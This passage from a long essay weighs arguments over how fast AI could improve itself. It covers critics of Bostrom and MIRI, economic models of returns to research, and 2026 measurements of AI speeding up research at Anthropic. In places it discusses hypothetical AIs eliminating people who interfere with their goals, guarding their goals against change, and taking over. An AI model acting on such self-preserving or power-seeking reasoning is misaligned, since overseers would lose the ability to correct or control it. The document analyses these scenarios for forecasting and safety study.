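The singularity also reminded Lanier of religion, with its end of days and all-powerful being. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he said that the dispute was "really about religion" and that calling it a debate was a mistake. The resemblance may explain why the idea attracts people, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Lanier did think human-like machines were likely by around 2100, according to Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014).

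Lanier's example of the translators matters more to the question of takeoff than he claimed. If a system can improve only by absorbing new work from people, it cannot get far ahead of them. Language models depend on people in the same way on a much larger scale, since developers trained them on much of the internet's text. But the dependence is not complete, because AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, and the theorems that OpenAI released in October 2026 were not in any collection of examples. People will probably be needed longest in work where only they can judge whether an answer is good.

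Lanier also warned against arguing from accelerating progress. When he said that scientists do not know how the brain represents most thoughts, people told him that knowledge was growing exponentially and would soon be complete. He called this absurd because nobody knew how far there was to go. His warning is a good objection to confident forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but it supports neither side of the debate over takeoff speed, because nobody has measured the distance from human level to superintelligence either.

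Lanier then imagined a cheap 3-D printed drone that can kill a person. Terrorists or an AI might launch swarms of them, and he thought it hardly mattered which. He wanted policy to deal with the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, because he thought the harm comes from there. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, published the same month, compared this to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence. MIRI is right that someone has to invent and direct the drones. But the example also shows a limit on speed, since a mind that improves overnight still has to get hold of machines that can act.

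### Whether a machine would want power

Pinker replied on Edge that people who fear AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that human despots are products of natural selection in one species of primate. The philosopher John Searle had gone further in his October review of Bostrom's book in *The New York Review of Books*, arguing that computers have no consciousness and therefore no beliefs or desires, so they cannot set out to destroy anyone.

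MIRI agreed with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, but argued that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would do best by turning all available resources into computers and getting rid of anyone who might interfere. Searle held that the chess computer Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of anything. MIRI replied in January 2015 that a person whose life depended on beating Deep Blue would care how good it was at winning, not whether it met a definition of "chess player".

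Russell, who had signed the *Independent* article with Hawking, made a related argument on Edge. It is very hard to give a machine an objective that covers everything people value, and a machine that pursues an incomplete objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Pinker's and Searle's objections do not answer this argument, which depends on neither ill will nor an intelligence explosion. A machine that makes very good decisions and has access to the world's infrastructure could do irreversible harm even if it took fifty years to become that capable. So MIRI and Russell had the better argument about motives, but it does not support a fast takeoff.

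### How far off human-level AI was

Three days before Edge published Lanier's talk, Brooks argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. Brooks had founded Rethink Robotics, and his previous company, iRobot, made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He wrote that the Roomba was perhaps the robot with the most will of its own in the world, yet it did not know that humans or houses exist. He thought AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years if people were "spectacularly lucky".

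Brooks did not think faster chips would close the gap. Winged aircraft had existed for more than a century before engineers at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Computers helped with the design, but the engineers mainly needed a mathematical understanding of how a wing stalls. This example counts against Bostrom's idea that a project could make rapid gains just by adding hardware. It is weaker evidence against rapid gains by a machine that can do the mathematics itself.

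The physicist Lee Smolin raised a similar doubt on Edge. He was puzzled that people who worried about a singularity seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law. MIRI answered that neither it nor Bostrom relied on such a prediction. Both expected human-level AI later than the experts did. In a 2013 survey of the most cited AI researchers, the median answers gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. Bostrom thought these answers left too little chance of its arriving after 2075, or even after 2100.

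In its January reply, MIRI called Brooks's point about flight "entirely correct" but denied that it affected Bostrom's argument. MIRI argued that a person can believe quantum computers will quickly transform cybersecurity once they exist without believing they will exist soon. It added that a distant date is little comfort if safety takes longer to work out than capability. If human-level AI were 200 years away and a safe version 250 years away, people would still have a problem.

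MIRI was right to separate the two questions, but it did little to support Bostrom's answer to the question about speed. It explained that he expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI because computers are cheaper and faster than human programmers, and because a program that improves its own planning could far outpace people "long before hitting diminishing marginal returns". Naam had disputed the claim about diminishing returns in February 2014.

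Brooks also contradicted himself on dates. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else and forecasters tended to place its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. Sotala commented that this was a reason to distrust confident predictions in either direction, including the prediction that human-level AI was centuries away.

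Russell gave a historical example of the danger. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a street in London. Russell borrowed Myhrvold's phrase "miracle of understanding" for an insight that makes the impossible possible, and noted that this one had come within hours. The example shows how suddenly an insight can arrive, but a model of takeoff based on nuclear physics should also include the more than nine years that passed before Fermi's team in Chicago produced a self-sustaining reaction.

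Brooks kept his position and gave a clearer test for it three years later. He wrote that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming class, so machines that rewrite their own code to keep improving were a long way off (Brooks 2017). This was a good test because a self-improving system has to read code. AI passed it within a few years and now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so his forecast of centuries is no longer credible.

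Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said in October 2014 that understanding the deep principles of the brain might take decades or even hundreds of years, and that engineers could not yet use such an understanding as a guide to building intelligent systems. Developers have since built language models without it, so his estimate is little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Brooks's doubts about robots have proved more accurate than his dates. In November 2026 Robohub reported that the AI100 study had listed embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, among the field's open grand challenges.

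### Kelly's missing ruler

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, replied to Lanier in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI* on his blog, The Technium. He had asked AI researchers whether AI performance was improving exponentially. They could show him exponential growth in inputs, such as processors, computing cycles and training data, but not in the resulting intelligence. Scores on particular skills, such as speech recognition, were leveling off as errors approached zero. Nobody had a way to measure intelligence as a whole, or even a working definition of it. Kelly concluded that AI was improving steadily but not exponentially, which would give people decades to respond.

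He expected people to use that time to correct their machines. He thought engineers would change an AI's algorithms if its decisions were illegal or unacceptable to its makers or customers. He knew of no decision by an AI that its creators had regretted. He accepted that the usefulness of AI might be growing exponentially, and compared it to electricity, which became far more useful over a century because people invented devices to run on it, although the current improved much less.

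Kelly thought it very unlikely that an AI would reprogram itself so that nobody else could change it. He could not see what advantage it would gain, and thought it might just as well let everyone edit it. He argued that human minds, the only self-aware minds we know of, cannot easily rewrite themselves, "except for a few yogis", and that there may be good evolutionary reasons for that. He also wanted people to treat AI as an opportunity, because to teach machines ethics they would have to work out their own, which he called "sloppy, slippery, inconsistent".

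Kelly's claim about inputs and outputs is the most important objection to a fast takeoff. If exponentially growing effort produces only steady gains in the ability to do AI research, Naam's exponential rule is about right, and a self-improving machine will soon improve only very slowly. But Kelly also said that there was no measure of intelligence, and without one he could not show whether output was growing exponentially or more slowly.

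Speech recognition cannot settle this, because a test with a maximum score makes any progress look as if it is slowing. If a program gets 20 percent of words wrong and halves its error rate every two years, its accuracy rises from 80 percent to 90, then 95, then 97.5, so each gain is half the size of the last. But the odds that it gets a given word right rise from 4:1 to 9:1, then 19:1, then 39:1, more than doubling each time. Evaluators have since looked for scales without a ceiling, such as how long a skilled person would need for the longest software task an AI can finish.

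MIRI's view of the record was close to Kelly's. It said that some kinds of hardware and software had improved exponentially and others had not, that some areas of AI had advanced rapidly recently, and that most areas of AI lacked good data for plotting a trend. MIRI did not think this hurt its case. That is true for its forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, but less true for Bostrom's chapter on takeoff. If nobody can say whether AI capability has been doubling, his example of a system that doubles its capacity every 18 months is only an assumption.

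A more capable AI can work on its successor, but better electric current does not design better generators, so the comparison with electricity leaves out what matters most for an explosion. Kelly's point about self-reprogramming has a similar gap. It may well be dangerous for a mind to edit itself while it is running, but it can help design and train a separate system, which is how AI companies already make new models.

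Kelly was wrong about regretted decisions. MIRI pointed to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 when a fault in the code of its automated system caused millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes. The system was not intelligent and did not improve itself, but it did damage faster than its owners could stop it. A slow takeoff would therefore not guarantee that people had time to react to each failure.

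### Davis and the single scale

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a more precise version of Kelly's complaint. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review dated October 23 and published the next year in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Davis (2014) argued that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity with a definite value and no upper limit. Davis granted that this simplification can be useful but thought Bostrom's case depended on it. Loosening it, he wrote, significantly weakens important parts of the argument, including the expectation that machines will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

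Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI on February 6, 2015, in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He wrote that the claims Davis attacked were all stronger than the ones Bostrom had made. Bostrom never said that intelligence could be infinite, that it could make a machine omnipotent or that building a generally intelligent machine would be easy. This correction is fair, but Davis's point about speed depends only on whether the abilities that make up intelligence rise together.

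The forum post *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* noted that Bostrom himself had rejected any single score for intelligence, writing that if people learned an AI had an IQ of 6,455, they would have no idea what it could do. But his equation for takeoff contains only one quantity for intelligence, and the post agreed that the chapter would have been stronger with several. It proposed treating intelligence as a list of abilities, each with its own recalcitrance. Under this model, a fast takeoff still happens unless the abilities that matter for further improvement meet a bottleneck.

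How much a system speeds up AI research depends largely on whether one ability can make up for another. Suppose the research needs coding and judgment about which ideas to try, and a system starts out equally good at both. Its coding ability doubles every month and its judgment doubles every two years. After a year, it is about 4,100 times better at coding but only 1.4 times better at judgment. If research needs the two in fixed proportion, the system does research 1.4 times faster. If the two add up, because good enough coding lets the system test every idea it has, it does research about 2,000 times faster. Davis was right that Bostrom's equation does not distinguish between these cases.

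Davis had a weaker argument about raw speed. He wrote that if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do anything the faster one can, given ten times as long. This is true, but the dispute is about time. In the forum post's example, a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it.

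Kelly returned to the subject in a 2017 essay that called belief in a superhuman AI takeover a myth, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and so "smarter than humans" means nothing. This is a stronger claim than Davis's but a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion, because a machine can still be better than people at everything AI research requires. Chalmers had already argued that an explosion needs only some ability that can amplify itself.

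Pinker made the clearest concession among the critics. In a 2022 exchange on the blog of the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, he admitted that large language models had refuted his intuitions about what a massively trained network could do. He still denied that they were a path to omniscience, and mocked the idea of intelligence as "some all-powerful elixir". The models have since provided mixed evidence on the question of separate abilities. Their skills in writing, coding and mathematics improved together, which Davis's argument gives no particular reason to expect, but their skill with physical objects lagged well behind.

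### A builder's view and a popular one

Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to create general AI, and had known Bostrom and Yudkowsky for years. In a long review for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, Goertzel (2015) agreed with Bostrom that the transition from human-level to radically superhuman AI would more likely take years than decades. He expected it to take significantly less than the 16 years between Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI (2029) and the singularity (2045). He reasoned that science often moves step by step until a breakthrough redirects a whole field.

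Goertzel expected a fairly fast takeoff but rejected most of the alarm. He objected that Bostrom treated possible outcomes as probable ones. Bostrom wrote of a fast takeoff, "Nobody even notices anything unusual before the game is already lost." Goertzel asked what the game was, and why anyone should assume that people would lose it, since the machine might help people or ignore them. He also thought that developers could test for some of the dangers in advance by studying when weaker systems turn against their makers.

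One of Goertzel's arguments was about competition but also bears directly on speed. Bostrom and MIRI expected a superintelligent machine to protect its goals from change and to improve itself, since both would help it achieve almost anything. Goertzel pointed out that the two can conflict. A system free to build any successor it can think of has more options than one that insists on a successor with the same identity and goals, so the freer system should win a contest between them.

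The same reasoning suggests that a machine's concern for its own goals could slow takeoff. Such a machine has to check that each new version shares those goals, a problem human researchers have found very hard. Until the machine solves it, every upgrade risks changing its goals, so it has reason to hold off. This would not slow takeoff if the machine does not care about keeping its goals, or if competitors that take the risk leave it behind.

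By 2016 the debate had reached web developers. Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer who ran the bookmarking service Pinboard, gave a talk called *Superintelligence* in which he set out the case for an intelligence explosion premise by premise before attacking it. He conceded that there might be minds evolution could never reach directly, just as it had to produce people before there could be motorcycles. Ceglowski (2016) also saw no reason to think that humans were near the limit of intelligence. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and he called this an empirical question that nobody knew how to answer.

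Ceglowski's objection about speed was that minds need a childhood. Even the cleverest person takes years of contact with the world to become intelligent, and events in the world happen over seconds or longer, however fast a machine thinks. The first AI would also have only people to learn from, so it would have to develop at their pace. Developers have since got around much of this by training models on recorded text, which computers read far faster than people write. They can also copy a trained model instead of training each one from scratch. But Ceglowski's point still applies to knowledge that nobody has written down yet. To learn whether a new drug works or a new way of training a large model is better, even a very fast mind has to run the experiment and wait for the result.

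## Whether AI research speeds up when AI does it

Bostrom and Naam both thought machines could one day do AI research, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Bostrom expected each improvement to bring the next one sooner, whereas Naam expected each to take more work than the last. Economists who study innovation have an equation that allows for either result, and most people who model takeoff now use some version of it:

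dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^m

A is the efficiency of AI software, or work per unit of computing power. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent m measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If m is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If m is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

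The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a team of constant size improves the software's efficiency by the same percentage every year. If b is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain shrinks by 29 percent each time efficiency doubles.

### The threshold at r = 1

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, L grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(m−b). Efficiency therefore grows faster than exponentially if the ratio r = m/b is above 1, exponentially if it equals 1, and more slowly if it is below 1. Naam's N² rule corresponds to r = 0.5.

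Suppose m is 0.6 and AI takes six months to double its own efficiency for the first time. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings.

| r | b | First four doublings | First thousandfold gain | Next thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 6, 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months | 2.9 years | 8.7 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6 months each | 5 years | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 6, 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months | 10 years | 40 years |

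At an r of 1.5, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 3.9 years. At an r of 0.75, each doubling takes 15 percent longer, so progress soon becomes slow, though it never stops.

The starting pace matters as much as r. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that pace in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Its median guess is that AI able to do all AI research would at first speed up software progress to 8 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a range from 2 to 32 times. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the first thousandfold gain would take about 6 months at an r of 1.5 and about 20 months at an r of 0.75. Both are moderate takeoffs in Bostrom's sense. Even at an r of 1.5, a thousandfold gain in three days would require the first doubling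 to take about 12 hours.

### The eighteen-fold fall behind Moore's law

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They measured research productivity by dividing each field's rate of progress by its number of researchers, which they estimated as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Thorstad reports that, by this measure, research productivity in computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in power about every two years only because the industry greatly increased its research effort.

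The same figures imply a high r, even though they look like strong support for Naam. Over those 43 years, chip power doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of chip power, so r is about 5. Research productivity falls whenever b is above 0, but an explosion needs b to be smaller than m, not zero.

An r of 5 for chips is probably too high, because it credits chip researchers with gains that came from better software, materials and tools made elsewhere. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in AI, raised the same concern about software in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* If progress in one area comes partly from progress elsewhere, the simple model overstates the case for a runaway. Chips, unlike software, also need factories, so their r does not carry over to AI.

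### Estimates of r for AI software

Estimating r for AI software requires knowing the yearly gain in efficiency and the yearly growth in research effort. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the gain in training efficiency at about threefold a year, meaning that developers need a third as much computing as a year earlier to train a model of the same quality. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts it at about sixfold. If research effort doubles every year, threefold gains imply an r of 1.6 and sixfold gains an r of 2.6.

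Epoch AI tried to measure r more carefully in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The paper surveyed estimation methods and applied them to computer chess, computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), and programs that solve logic puzzles and optimization problems. Chess had the best data, from the development of the open-source program Stockfish, and its estimated r was 0.825. The survey's median estimates were above 1, but Erdil and colleagues called their conclusions tentative. They also found that the usual shortcut, dividing the growth of output by the growth of effort, probably overstates r substantially for chess.

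*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, drew on these results and took 1.25 as its standard value of r. With an m of 0.4, this gave a b of 0.32, which the model treated as uncertain by about a factor of ten. If b ranged from 0.1 to 1, r would range from 4 down to 0.4. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared the rate of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that progress was probably outpacing the growth in effort needed to sustain it. Forethought's later model used a median r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

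All these ranges include 1, and more data of the same kind would not narrow them much, because computing power grew alongside the number of researchers. The forum post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* gives figures of a three- to fourfold gain in algorithms each year, a doubling of research labor and a fourfold increase in hardware. A gain of 3.5 times is 1.8 doublings. If labor produced all of that gain, r is 1.8. But if a doubling of hardware helps as much as a doubling of labor, three doublings of input produced the 1.8 doublings of output, and r for labor alone is 0.6. The same data are therefore consistent with r above or below 1, depending on how much of the progress came from computing power.

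*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that some software improvements work only at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power and relatively small gains otherwise. The paper also objects that existing estimates measure the efficiency of training, while an AI workforce grows with the efficiency of running models. Nobody knows whether r is similar for running models. However, a more capable AI may be a better researcher as well as cheaper to run, so counting only efficiency may understate the feedback.

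AI research has also used up some of its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A developer can make each improvement only once.

That paper also drops the assumption that AI does all the research. Some tasks remain for people, and their share shrinks as AI improves. Research capacity then grows as fast as software efficiency adds AI labor or as fast as the remaining human tasks stop limiting the work, whichever is slower. Suppose m/b is 1.25. If each doubling of efficiency also doubles research capacity, r is 1.25 and progress accelerates. If the human tasks let capacity double only half as fast as efficiency, the effective r is 0.625 and progress slows. A high r for software is therefore not enough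 for progress to accelerate if AI is slow to take over the last tasks.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed the evidence on r and called it inconclusive. It also cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines matching people at every task. Even if r is below 1, progress would stay faster than its old pace as long as companies keep buying computers. For example, if AI does all the research, r is 0.8 and hardware doubles every year, software efficiency in the model eventually doubles four times a year.

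### Thorstad's case against a long acceleration

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it surpasses human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. He considers this claim extraordinary and thinks it needs extraordinary evidence, so it is not enough to show that such growth is possible or that AI is improving quickly now.

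His example of growth that did not last is the world's population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 paper fitted a curve to population growth that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect about 11 billion people in 2100. The example is a good warning against extending curves, but the cause of the slowdown does not apply to AI. Population growth slowed mainly because richer families chose to have fewer children, and a company that can afford more AI researchers has no similar reason to run fewer of them.

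Thorstad then argues that research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. Besides Moore's law, he cites medicine, where US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, developed countries raised research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He adds that AIs doing research would not escape this, because the problems themselves are hard, whoever works on them.

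This is right, but it shows only that b is above 0, not that r is below 1. Defenders of an explosion usually build a b above 0 into their models, as Thorstad acknowledges. The question is whether the number of researchers can grow faster than the problems get harder. Forethought estimates that human research effort grows about 4 percent a year, while the work AI could do for research grows about 25-fold a year. At rates like these, a field could have steeply diminishing returns and still progress much faster than it does today, at least until the supply of computers stops growing.

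Bostrom's example assumes that chipmakers kept their effort constant, and Thorstad, like Hoffman, objects that they did not. Thorstad concludes from the Moore's law figures that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth. He seems to mix two measures of progress, doublings and absolute gains. Bostrom's equation uses absolute gains, and a doubling from 1 million to 2 million adds far more units than one from 1 to 2. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of units chipmakers added each year grew about 3 million-fold while research effort grew 18-fold, so effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If chip power stands for intelligence, Bostrom's model still produces an intelligence explosion after Thorstad's correction for rising effort.

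Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that chip power is not a valid measure of intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If the same relationship holds for intelligence in every domain, computing power would have to grow much faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

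Models based on efficiency avoid this problem because they count AI researchers, so they work even if no individual researcher becomes more intelligent. But they support a weaker conclusion, because a huge workforce of human-level researchers could transform technology without being the vastly superhuman mind that Thorstad doubts. The workforce would have to use its labor to build such a mind, and the estimates of r provide little evidence about how hard that is.

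Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers had argued that a small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, leads to a large difference in what they design. Thorstad says this single case comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. The first objection also applies to every estimate of r, since they all describe past research by people. An r of 1.2 today could fall below 1 as AI software approaches the best possible design.

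Thorstad's remaining objections, about bottlenecks and physical limits, have less to do with r than with whether a research workforce can get the computers and run the experiments it needs.

### How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Researchers can now measure how much AI helps people do research, but they can't yet measure what happens when AI does all of it. Even where AI writes most of the code, people still have to choose the experiments, interpret the results and decide what goes into the next model.

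METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known controlled trial in 2025. It gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer data suggest that later models do speed developers up. But the trial no longer gives reliable results, because many developers now refuse to do some kinds of work without AI, probably the kinds it helps with most.

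Companies have relied on surveys instead. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had used in a report on risk. METR thought the answers provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier studies had shown that people judge their own speed badly. By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

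The most important measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many tests, and they could include models Anthropic had not released. They found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress in one. METR's overall judgment was that progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

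METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's interviews suggested that AI mostly assisted researchers instead of working independently. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he added that METR had found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

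Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing the evidence would help others go faster. METR's conclusion still has some weight, because METR took no payment and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but readers have to trust its judgment.

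METR's estimate of the acceleration also depends on its method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to tests than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's reservations, that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

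A doubling of the pace does not by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on the original index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Better training methods can therefore produce an acceleration of this size while people do most of the research. Without the evidence that Anthropic removed, it is hard to rule out a similar cause for part of the recent acceleration.

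The staff's estimate of 12 and METR's estimate of 2 could both be right. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply AI made progress 1.7 times as fast. That gain of 0.7 is about 80 percent of the 0.9 gain METR measured. If labor became 12 times as productive and progress became only 1.7 times as fast, each doubling of labor raised the pace by about 16 percent. Research would then depend much more on other things, such as experiments, than on the labor that AI supplies. The simpler explanation is that the staff overestimated, as the developers in METR's trial did. Under either explanation, the company's progress is not 12 times as fast.

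### Whether crossover has happened

Crossover is the point at which a system's improvement starts to come mainly from its own work. One way to test for it is to estimate how much slower progress would be without AI. By METR's figures, Anthropic's pace would fall from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.2 times, so AI accounts for about 38 percent of current progress. That share would be about 18 percent if the true acceleration is 1.3 times, and about 53 percent if it is 3 times. By this test, Anthropic was probably slightly short of crossover in October 2026.

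If the people left instead, progress would fall much further, because AI cannot yet make the most important contributions by itself. People and AI now depend on each other, so the shares of progress that would be lost without each can add up to more than 100 percent. Bostrom also counted the rest of the world's contribution, and Anthropic depends on other companies for its chips and on published research for many of its ideas. Crossover in his sense has therefore not happened, even though AI probably now writes more code than people do.

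Anthropic set a warning threshold that is easier to measure: AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

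### The forecast of an explosion in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's report. It forecasts a milestone well beyond crossover, the "superhuman AI researcher", which exists when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues all expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

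In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had expected the milestone sooner than anyone else in the group, but had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Even with his assumptions, the group's model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. METR's report was the most important reason for the change.

Lifland and colleagues compared several methods:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
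|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth of AI's help with research as test scores rise | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | Median of February 2027 |

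The simple methods mostly assume that automation will not raise the pace, so their dates might be too late. The full model includes that feedback and gives the earliest date. When the group also required the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from one company and two rely on its employees' opinions of their own speed. The last row assumes the 1.7 figure is correct. If the 1.4 figure, which includes all developers, is closer to the truth and AI caused 80 percent of the change, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3, which would have surprised few people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

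The group's own record is another reason for caution. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a takeoff in 2027, though Kokotajlo said his own forecast was already somewhat later. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's old model had, partly because it assumed less help from AI before then. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said the evidence behind them had improved.

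A forecast that moved by years in each direction within twelve months should have wide error bars, though it was sensible to change it as the evidence changed, and the group publishes its methods so that others can check them. Lifland and colleagues say that they wrote the November update quickly, that the modeling may contain errors, and that they could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been wrong. Other forecasters who take an explosion seriously have given later dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written before METR's report, estimates the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent, up from about 15.

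Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's findings and thought the published evidence was only the part of the case that Anthropic allowed METR to make. The 2027 forecast also requires that nothing slow research as AI takes over more of it. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power, experiments or data would do this within twelve months. But it had changed its mind about these limits several times during the eleven weeks, was not confident in its answer, and could not publish the analysis.

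## Whether computing power and experiments hold research back

Doubts like METR's about what might slow AI research predate the 2026 data. In 2014, Hertling rejected a hard takeoff partly because his imagined first AI had only enough hardware to test one idea at a time. At 12 hours each, testing 1,000 ideas would take it 1.4 years.

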